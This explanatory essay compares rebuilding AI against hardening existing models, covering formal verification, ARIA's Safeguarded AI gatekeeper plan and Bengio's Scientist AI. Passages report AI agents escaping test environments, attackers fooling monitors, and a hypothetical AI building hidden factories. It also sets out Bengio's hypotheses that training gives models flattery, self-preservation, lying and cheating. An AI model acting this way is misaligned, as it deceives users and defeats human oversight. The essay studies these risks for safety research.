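# Rebuilding AI for safety or hardening the models that exist

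## What it means to rebuild AI or to patch it

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These systems are very capable, but their developers cannot say exactly what the systems will do in every situation. Safety researchers have responded in two broad ways. Some want a clean-slate design, a new system that does not have to stay compatible with the one it would replace, so that people can check its safety before relying on it. Others favour hardening, which means making existing models safer through successive changes, called patches, while keeping the basic design.

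Engineers faced this choice long before AI. They have rewritten operating systems and web browsers from scratch, and they have tried to redesign the Internet. In each case the new design had to displace a system that already had users and years of accumulated fixes. One important difference between AI and those systems is how developers make it.

### How developers make a deep-learning model

A deep-learning model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two units, which are loosely inspired by brain cells and arranged in layers. Text or an image enters as numbers, each layer combines its inputs according to its weights and passes the result on, and the last layer gives the output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, an algorithm adjusts the weights during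 training whenever the model makes a mistake, so nobody sets them by hand. Over many rounds, the layers begin to respond to patterns that no one specified. In an image model, the early layers may detect edges and the deeper ones whole faces.

Developers first pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. A language model, for instance, is trained to predict the next fragment of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in total. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but has had little training in how to behave. In post-training, people judge the model's answers, and reinforcement learning, which works by reward and penalty, shifts the weights towards the answers they prefer. In mathematics and programming,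 an automatic check can supply the reward instead. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5.

No one writes down a language model's behaviour at any stage. A programmer can find and change the line of code that makes a bank's program refuse transfers above a limit, but there is no such line behind a language model's refusal to help build a bomb. The tendency to refuse is somewhere in the weights, and training put it there because refusing earned reward on a finite set of examples.

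OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes as the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version is based on five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. These are written in ordinary prose, and nobody can check a set of weights against them the way an engineer checks that a valve never opens past a certain angle. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and gives several reasons why OpenAI's models fall short of it: training may lag behind the text or teach the wrong thing by accident, training can never cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then act differently somewhere new. Rewriting the document would not fix the last two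 problems. When the October version came out, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### Testing and proof

A model's weights contain no specification, so developers find out what the model does by testing it. Testing means running a system on some cases and looking at the results. Formal verification means proving that the system meets a written specification in every case covered by a mathematical description of the system. A very small program is enough to show how much the two differ.

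Suppose a function takes two 32-bit whole numbers, low and high, and returns their midpoint. Each input has 2^32 possible values, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, about 18 billion billion. *Formal Verification*, a course at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, gives the example of a tester that runs ten tests every nanosecond. At that speed, one machine would need about 58 years to try all the pairs. A thousand machines could do it in three weeks, so testing every pair is impractical but possible. With 64-bit inputs, one machine would need around 10^21 years.

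A proof takes a few lines. The specification is that the answer never falls outside the range from low to high, for any inputs where neither is negative and low does not exceed high. The program computes the answer as low + (high − low)/2, rounding the half down. The difference high − low lies between 0 and high, so it fits in 32 bits. Half of it lies between 0 and high − low, so adding that half to low gives at least low and at most high. The proof doesn't depend on particular values, so it holds for every permitted pair, and it would also work for 64-bit numbers.

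Jon Bentley used the more obvious formula, (low + high)/2, in a search program in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, where he both proved the program correct and tested it. Some two decades later Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, explained in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that it contained a bug. An ordinary signed 32-bit number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, their sum overflows to roughly −1.19 billion, and the computed midpoint is about −597 million. Bloch had made the same mistake in Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Bentley's reasoning was correct for mathematical whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but a computer's whole numbers do. A proof applies to a description of the machine, so somebody still has to check that the description matches the real machine. Bloch advised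 programmers to test their programs as well as prove them correct.

Decades earlier, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had gone further and concluded from the same kind of arithmetic that programmers have a duty to give their programs a structure people can reason about. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers, and calculated that testing every case would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats such a device as a black box can test only a negligible fraction of the cases, so to be convinced that it works, one has to look inside and reason from its structure.

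Deep learning systems are hard to prove things about. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments can receive 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 fragments each. That is too many to test, but a proof can cover infinitely many cases if it has a specification and a usable structure to work with. The midpoint proof worked because the formula has three operations and everybody knows what each one does. In a neural network, an optimisation process sets billions of weights, and no designer gives any of them a purpose.

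Developers therefore test a sample of a system's possible behaviour, using test sets and red teams, people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour on purpose. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grant that this finds real faults but point out that it gives no measurable guarantee about the faults it misses. In their example, users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had it evaluated in detail over several months. They propose instead to prove safety relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Bentley's difficulty would return there on a much larger scale, since a description of the world can be wrong in many more ways than a description of integers. Verification methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems,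 according to Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

### Four options and the ground between them

Proposals for safer AI differ mainly in how much of the existing system they would keep.

Replacing the learned core keeps the least of the existing system. Supporters of this option want people to be able to read the core or prove things about it, so they would replace its mass of weights with something more clearly structured. *ASI Safety*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists several such plans. In one, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose AI programs that carry proofs of their own safety, running on chips that will not run anything without such a proof. CeSIA judged all the plans far from complete and observed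 that they carry a high safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes with choosing the safer design.

Developers could also keep neural networks and change what they train them for. Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would have a network estimate how probable things are instead of pursuing goals. Its weights would be no easier to interpret than those of today's networks, so any argument that it is safe has to be based on how it was trained.

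Other researchers leave the model as it is but don't trust it, so they place checks around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read its written reasoning, and a sandbox that limits what it can access. Nearly every leading system has checks of this kind, although Casper and colleagues note that their rigour varies and that attackers can fool monitors too. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two checks each miss one dangerous output in a hundred, and their failures are independent, the pair misses one in ten thousand. But independence is a strong assumption when the checks are themselves language models with similar training, because a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other.

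Hardening the model itself keeps the most of the existing AI. Developers train the model on attacks that have worked (adversarial training), suppress its dangerous knowledge, or give it further rounds of feedback. Casper and colleagues call adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". Skilled attackers still get through consistently, but they have to work much harder than before, which is worthwhile for many purposes.

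Many proposals fall between rebuilding and patching. A developer who removes texts about biological hazards from the pretraining data keeps the same architecture and training goal, but has to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage. The change therefore costs as much as a rebuild, even though the ideas behind the model stay the same. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model made this way was over ten times more resistant to learning the dangerous material later than models that relied on post-training safeguards. Scientist AI is also hard to classify. It could replace today's AI agents, or it could monitor them and block actions that seem too likely to break a safety rule, in which case a clean-slate design would be added to existing systems. Formal verification cannot yet handle a frontier model, but it may be able to handle the ordinary software that confines one,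 or the code that one writes.

Rebuilding and patching are therefore two ends of a range. A person can sensibly want filters this year, a different training goal in the next generation of models and a provable core some day. The remaining disagreement is about money, talent and time, because a research group that spends a year on one of these has less time for the others.

### Prosaic alignment

Much of the case for staying with current methods goes back to June 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems, such as how to stop a system from causing side effects. A good deal of earlier writing on advanced AI had treated it in the abstract, but people could start on these problems with existing techniques.

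Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, made the general argument that November under the name "prosaic AI alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Christiano used "prosaic AI" to mean a system that could replicate human behaviour and was built by adding computing power to known learning methods and adjusting the details, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. He also thought that nobody knew how to align such a system, since reinforcement learning could maximise a score that a computer can easily calculate but gave no way to make a machine act on human wishes. He argued that waiting until the system existed would teach researchers little that they needed. They would find out which architecture worked best, but no alignment proposal of the time depended on that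 information to make progress.

Some researchers, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thought the task was probably infeasible and wanted a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano replied that anyone claiming the task was impossible had to rule out every solution people might find, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. He added that if the pessimists were right, the world needed to know early, because it would then have to rely on coordination between developers to prevent catastrophe. Opinions at MIRI also varied. In the 2016 conference talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI researcher presented a new project based on the assumption that future general AI might share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the time.

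Ten years later, AI development matches the prosaic scenario. Most of the leading general-purpose models use one type of neural network, the transformer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes their recent gains largely to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. This vindicates Christiano's choice of problem, but it does little to settle the pessimists' doubt about whether the problem has a solution.

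Prosaic alignment is also broader than hardening, though the two are easy to confuse. Christiano took the general technique as given, which leaves researchers free to discard any particular model. Training a neural network for an entirely different purpose is still prosaic in his sense, even though it would feel like a rebuild to a company that had to retire its main product.

### Five questions about any replacement

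The chances of replacing an existing browser, network protocol or language model depend heavily on the answers to the same five questions.

1. **What knowledge does the old system hold?** Old software is full of fixes for situations that its designers never foresaw. A trained model holds whatever it absorbed from its training examples, and a successor without those weights has to get the same competence from somewhere.

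2. **Is that knowledge written down as tests?** Builders who have a conformance suite, a set of tests that says what any replacement must do, can tell when they have finished. AI has benchmarks, and OpenAI has published an evaluation suite for its Model Spec, but that suite covers the document with a small number of representative examples.

3. **Who pays to switch?** The people who bear the cost are often not the ones who gain. A developer who accepts a safety tax alone may lose customers to one who does not, and CeSIA accordingly expects that the plans to replace the learned core would need international cooperation.

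4. **Does the old system keep improving?** A replacement has to compete with the incumbent as it stands on the day the replacement is ready, which may be years after the plan.

5. **Can engineers replace its parts one at a time?** Where they can, incremental replacement keeps the system in use throughout, and a failed step costs one part. The filters and monitors around a language model come apart in this way. The weights, so far, mostly do not.

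## Guaranteed safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Guaranteed safe AI is a plan to give AI systems the kind of proof that the midpoint program had. David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors introduced the name in a May 2024 paper, applying it to a family of proposals that included several of their own. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, well-known researchers who have warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Dalrymple, the lead author, was by then running a British government programme to build a version of the idea. The programme had a budget, a timetable and stated assumptions about how AI would develop, so the plan can be compared with what happened.

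### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose a company wants an AI system to control the large batteries that balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers can read every command the system sends, but whether a command to release 50 megawatts is safe depends on the state of the grid. A proof of safety therefore has to cover what happens after the command.

The designers therefore start with a world model, which gives the probabilities of what may happen next for each state of the grid and each action. Where they can't put a probability on something, they can list the possibilities and require the proof to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because a model of it that was both accurate and readable would itself amount to a general AI. If the proof covers every pattern of demand that the wires can carry, the designers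 don't have to predict when a household will switch on its kettle.

The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model. A policy is the system's way of choosing its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. For the grid, the number could be the probability of a blackout within a year. The authors would like public deliberation to settle how high a probability is acceptable.

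The verifier calculates that number, or an upper limit on it, and the company may switch the controller on only if the result is acceptable. The controller can remain an unreadable neural network, as long as the verifier can establish what its actions lead to. Finding a proof about a complicated system is hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one mechanically. An untrusted AI can therefore look for the proof. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects its proof.

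The authors also expect the world to be easier to describe than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. They concede that this may not hold in every field, and that where it doesn't, researchers might do better to make the AI's policy itself readable.

The paper grades the possible approaches to each of the three parts by how much safety they would give if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

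| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people can test against scientific ones | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
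| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests that a program varies at random from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
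| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would reach every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a figure for how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

On these scales a leading chatbot has roughly a level 2 specification, since its developer writes the rules in prose and the model interprets them. It has no explicit world model, and its verification, by red teams and automated attacks, is somewhere between levels 1 and 5. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Testers at level 7 would eventually reach every possible input but, unlike those at level 8, they don't know how much they have covered when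 they stop.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The product of all this work is a conditional statement. Write π for the policy, W for the world model and ε for a small number:

P(harm | π, W) ≤ ε

If the world behaves as W describes, π causes harm with probability at most ε. The proof does not apply if the world behaves differently.

Let δ be the probability that W is wrong in a way that matters. In the worst case, harm is certain whenever W is wrong, which gives a bound on harm in the real world:

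P(harm) ≤ (1 − δ)ε + δ

Suppose a proof puts ε at one in a million, and the engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance (δ) that their world model is wrong. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.01000099, or about 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times weaker than the number in the proof. Reducing ε to one in a billion would still leave the bound at about 1 per cent, while halving δ would roughly halve it.

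The actual risk may be much lower than the bound, because a wrong model often does no damage. If harm followed in only one in a thousand cases where the model was wrong, the total risk would be about 11 in a million. But an attacker, or an AI searching hard for ways to reach a goal, may find the situations that the model gets wrong, and then the bound is the more realistic figure. No theorem supplies δ, so people have to estimate it from experience with similar models. Bentley's midpoint proof had an ε of zero, but its model of the computer was wrong for very large arrays.

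Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps, relative to a world model that has probability δ of being wrong at each step. In the real world, the policy then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. If δ is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 99 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000.

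For this reason the paper includes precautions other than proof. Operators can approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing the approval. They can also watch for readings that don't fit the world model, and hand control to a simple backup when they see any. Switching the system off may not be an option, for instance when it is driving a car. Designers could also make W more cautious by adding possibilities to it, which lowers δ. But the proof must then cover more cases, and the only policy that passes may be one that does very little.

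### Modelling bodies, databases and people

Most of the criticism is about δ, although the critics do not put it that way. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. One example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the code would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect code would reduce the chance of failure from about 50 per cent to about 40.

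Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. One example in the 2024 framework is an AI system that accepts an order for synthetic DNA only if the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replied that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google's scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of one brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

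One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a straw man, because the framework paper also proposes a much narrower guarantee, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list, without anyone having to simulate a body. Both versions are in the paper, so Dickson and the reader each have a point. The narrow guarantee looks feasible and could stop someone from ordering smallpox, but it would not stop new viruses that are missing from the list, which were Dickson's main concern.

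Steve Omohundro, one of the framework's authors, gave a more general answer in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that the world's five million bridges rarely fall down because engineers follow design rules they can check and know the conditions under which their equations hold, rather than trying to verify arbitrary bridges. He wants people to design software and hardware the same way, so that a proof is possible from the start.

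Omohundro also pointed out that people can often prove a limit on what a system will do without simulating it. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving with velocity v, has acceleration −kx/m. Its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², changes at the rate mv × (−kx/m) + kxv = 0, so it stays the same. Since ½kx² can never be more than E, the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, and proving this doesn't require calculating its path. Control engineers certify much more complicated machines by finding similar quantities, called Lyapunov functions.

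Other commenters doubted that anyone would find such a neat quantity for a large neural network. One gave an example from ordinary software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of harmless-looking requests, because the proof would have to describe every system on the internet that the program might reach.

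Omohundro replied that infrastructure should refuse any request from an AI unless the AI supplies a proof that the request obeys the rules. This requirement protects the infrastructure whose owners adopt it. When another commenter described an AI that builds its own factories in a hidden place, Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge and called the transition the period of highest risk.

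"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" anticipated the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. It answered that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI could reliably carry out intricate, dangerous plans only if accurate world models are possible. The argument about dangerous plans is weaker than it looks, because an AI trying to steal money needs an accurate picture of one route that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every route the AI might take. Dalrymple and colleagues also pointed out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down. This point is harder to dismiss, since someone who relies on a tested but unproved chatbot also assumes that the world will resemble the tests, and has no list of assumptions to check.

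### Writing down what counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, designers would still have to write the specification. People disagree about what counts as harmful advice, for example, and whether a piece of advice turns out badly may depend on facts that nobody in the conversation knows. Designers can choose something easier to measure that usually correlates with harm, but a system that optimises hard against that measure may break the correlation, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because even with unlimited data, several different sets of preferences can usually explain the same choices.

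Dalrymple and colleagues accept all this but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. They recommend specifying the whole system instead of its parts. For example, it is possible to state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise one in a camera image. AI could also help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

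Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical, and describes a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The result is therefore a limited problem for guaranteed safe AI, which leaves the search to machines and only needs the check to be easy. Omohundro's engineers could also avoid the hard cases by choosing designs that are easy to verify, but neither answer helps if the specification fails to capture what people meant.

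### The gatekeeper

Hatfield-Dodds also objected on commercial grounds, welcoming formally verified tools but arguing that a plan to build them instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the safety tax to fall with use, because developers could reuse specifications and proof methods, whereas they must repeat a thorough set of tests for each new model. Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, would rather make it illegal to build general AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The British programme was an attempt to show that the tax could be low enough for people to accept.

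The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds ambitious research that might not otherwise happen. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which ARIA calls a thesis and first published in February 2024, set out the case for the agency's programme of the same name. The plan kept large neural networks. Developers would hold the most capable general models in a secure facility and use them to produce narrower AI systems, each with a proof of safety for one job. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

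Under Dalrymple's plan, several adapted copies of a general model would work together. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review each change as programmers review code. Dalrymple wanted to limit these copies to roughly human ability. Others, which could be far more capable, would search for proofs. A training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. When the verifier found a situation in which the network broke the specification, that situation would go into the training data. Only a network with a valid certificate would leave the facility.

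The thesis gives an example of a specification that requires the AI to have less than a one in ten thousand chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that never acts passes this test automatically, so designers need a separate measure of whether the system is useful.

Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the method by the end of the programme in at least one area where it would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials. He also meant the demonstration to have political effects. In a simplified game-theory model, rival developers would all find it worthwhile to keep superhuman AI behind gatekeepers if the world became safe enough within 15 years to release it, and if the gatekeepers yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. The plan therefore allowed for a safety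 tax of up to 95 per cent of that value, but only if every developer accepted it.

The programme had £59 million and three parts: tools for writing and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. In its June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA offered £18 million to a single British non-profit to do all the machine-learning work. Companies and universities could not host the research directly, and applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources.

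The timetable was tight. The machine-learning group would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The theorists would finish designing the mathematical language in September 2026, and the programmers would finish the software in August or September 2027, so the group would have had the complete tools for about four months. ARIA also asked applicants to predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI, so it knew that outside models might contribute to that progress.

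### General models arrive first

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would probably choose no applicant, because many of the capabilities it needed would now arrive soon "by default". The agency's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed that they should.

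The machine-learning group would have spent two years making general models better at formal mathematics, but AI companies seemed likely to do most of that work anyway. The £18 million went instead to the tools, which those companies might not have built. ARIA also widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. As an early goal, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet rather than through dedicated wires.

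ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of funding for applications of AI in physical systems, which it announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page early in 2026. Projects from the first round could finish. One of those teams had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

ARIA's reason was that the pace of progress had falsified the programme's starting hypothesis, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. This reason had little to do with proofs. Gatekeepers depend on the hypothesis because they protect people only from models that stay behind them. A customer who can already use a powerful general model directly has less reason to wait for a certified narrow one.

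Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, then became its director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. The second thesis appeared in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. AI agents can now write code far faster than people can check it, and the programme aims to let them also prove that the code is correct.

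Ammann describes one tool for this aim, a database of programs, specifications and proofs that many AI agents can work on at once and that can require a valid proof before accepting a change. Other teams are designing ways for people to examine the specifications. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. This is consistent with the bound, where improving ε helps little once δ is larger. The thesis also treats one of Dickson's objections as an open problem. Dickson had asked how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that their machine was the one in the proof, and Ammann wants certificates that a regulator or another company can match to the right system.

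### Proofs for cybersecurity

The programme's main test is now in cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May 2026, offered £20 million to teams that build important security software and prove its main properties with the help of AI. HACMS, an American military research programme, had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers.

Cybersecurity suits the method because the world model is comparatively small. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to make code behave in a way its designers didn't intend, and engineers can in principle describe everything the code does. That description doesn't cover attacks that trick employees or exploit badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or signals that leak from the hardware. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks,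 so preventing all of them would still leave more than half of the cost.

The agency planned to fund three to six teams, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone uses the last week to review the results and choose a harder target. In 2024 Dalrymple had criticised red-teaming because people can never try everything. In this programme, the proof already covers every input that the specification allows for, so the red team tests δ by looking for mistakes in the specification and in the assumptions about the machine.

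AI seems able to supply much of the proof. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications, for which models had to write programs and prove them correct. Models with no special training succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for general mathematics. Current models should do better. Every task came with a finished specification, so the benchmark does not measure how well AI can decide what a program ought to do.

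ARIA planned for the projects to start on 1 September 2026. The first round of applications has closed. On its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says it will announce the successful teams in the coming months and is accepting further applications on a rolling basis. No red team has yet reported on a system from this call.

### Overtaken or absorbed

This history can easily be read as a defeat. The main machine-learning work was due to begin two years after Dalrymple published the plan, and by then the existing technology had advanced too far. The programme has dropped its physical demonstrations and no longer counts on the international agreement that would have made gatekeepers the normal way to use powerful AI. It now hopes to verify mostly ordinary software, such as firewalls, which is useful but doesn't limit what a general AI will do.

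The other reading is that general models took over work the programme would otherwise have had to pay for. Dei Vilkinsons, the head of HASH, a company that leads one of the research areas, supports this view. Vilkinsons (2026) wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that people originally thought leading models needed fine-tuning, or further training, before anyone could use the mathematical tools, but no longer think so. That freed £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, for the tools. The plan always relied on general models to do the work, so their improvement also made the rest of the project easier.

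The second reading is right about the search for proofs and probably right about the drafting of formal models. It is less convincing about the training process meant to produce networks that are easy to verify. Dalrymple expected many, but not all, of the missing capabilities to arrive by default, and Ammann gives no example of a general model that does the work of that training process.

The reading does not hold for the political half of the plan, which better models harmed. The 2024 argument was that developers would accept a small share of AI's value for some years in return for safety. Companies can agree to that more easily before unrestricted AI is on sale than afterwards, when they would have to give up existing products. The programme could hand its machine-learning work to the companies building general models, but it could not get them to accept this trade.

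Its new direction also depends more on those companies' models behaving well. A small checker can catch a false proof, whoever wrote it, but it will accept a correct proof of the wrong specification. AI now helps to write specifications too. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether to assume that leading models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

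## Scientist AI: keeping neural networks but changing what they are trained to do

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, doubts that leading models will stay steerable if companies keep training them as they do now. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked real organisations. That September, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that both stages of training give models goals that nobody intended.

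In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text by people who had goals, and it picks up those goals along with the patterns in the text. The rewards of reinforcement learning stop when training ends, but the system keeps acting as if they were still coming. Many of the resulting goals are vague or unstated. Human raters often prefer a flattering answer to a true one, so a model trained on their approval learns to flatter. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so training can favour self-preservation even though no developer asked for it. Self-preservation is also a common theme in the human writing used for pretraining.

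Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses, and they are hard to test separately because the leading models go through both stages. If they are right, larger models with longer training will search more effectively for ways to reach unintended goals, and penalising each kind of bad behaviour as it appears will not remove the cause.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, wants to remove it with Scientist AI, which changes both the format of a network's training data and the training objective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The main component of Scientist AI is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. For the statement that it will rain in Montreal on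 1 January 2030, the Predictor might return 0.05. Developers would not start from the weights of an existing language model, so they would have to repeat pretraining.

### Turning text into evidence

A language model that reads "our product is safe" learns that these words tend to follow certain others. LawZero would instead convert this sentence into a record that Company X stated on a particular date that its product is safe. Bengio and colleagues call the record a communication act and the conversion contextualization. Only direct measurements, outputs of programs that have run, and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else, including greetings and opinions, becomes a communication act. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it can be true that Yoshua said it.

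Whether the product really is safe becomes a latent variable, which means something that nobody observed but that may explain what people did observe. The Predictor should give it the probability that follows from weighing all the evidence, known as the Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with a prior, P₀, which assigns a probability to every possible explanation of the world before any data come in and favours the simpler ones. Explanations that fit the dataset Dₙ then gain weight:

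Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question and x is any context that comes with it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all such products are safe. Makers of safe products call them safe 95 per cent of the time, and makers of unsafe ones do so 80 per cent of the time. A company's claim that its product is safe then raises the probability that it is safe from 50 per cent to only 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80), or about 54 per cent, because most companies would make the claim either way. If an independent laboratory then finds no fault, which happens with 90 per cent of safe products and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, the probability rises to about 84 per cent.

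No computer can do this calculation exactly for everything people have written, so the network has to approximate it. A second trained component, the Explainer, suggests latent statements relevant to a query, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages over several sets of them. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true among its suggestions. This trains the Predictor to judge truth even in subjects where nearly all the data are people's assertions.

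Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. An existing language model would be the obvious tool for converting so much text, but any systematic mistakes it made would become part of the evidence.

The Scientist AI proposal also assumes, without proof, that the network will interpret a statement in factual form the way people do. The argument is that a wrong interpretation would fit badly with the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions elsewhere in the data. The proposed test uses pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what somebody claimed. If the assumption failed, the Predictor would answer questions about the world with a good estimate of what people say about it, which is close to what language models already do.

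### Training that ignores the effects of a prediction

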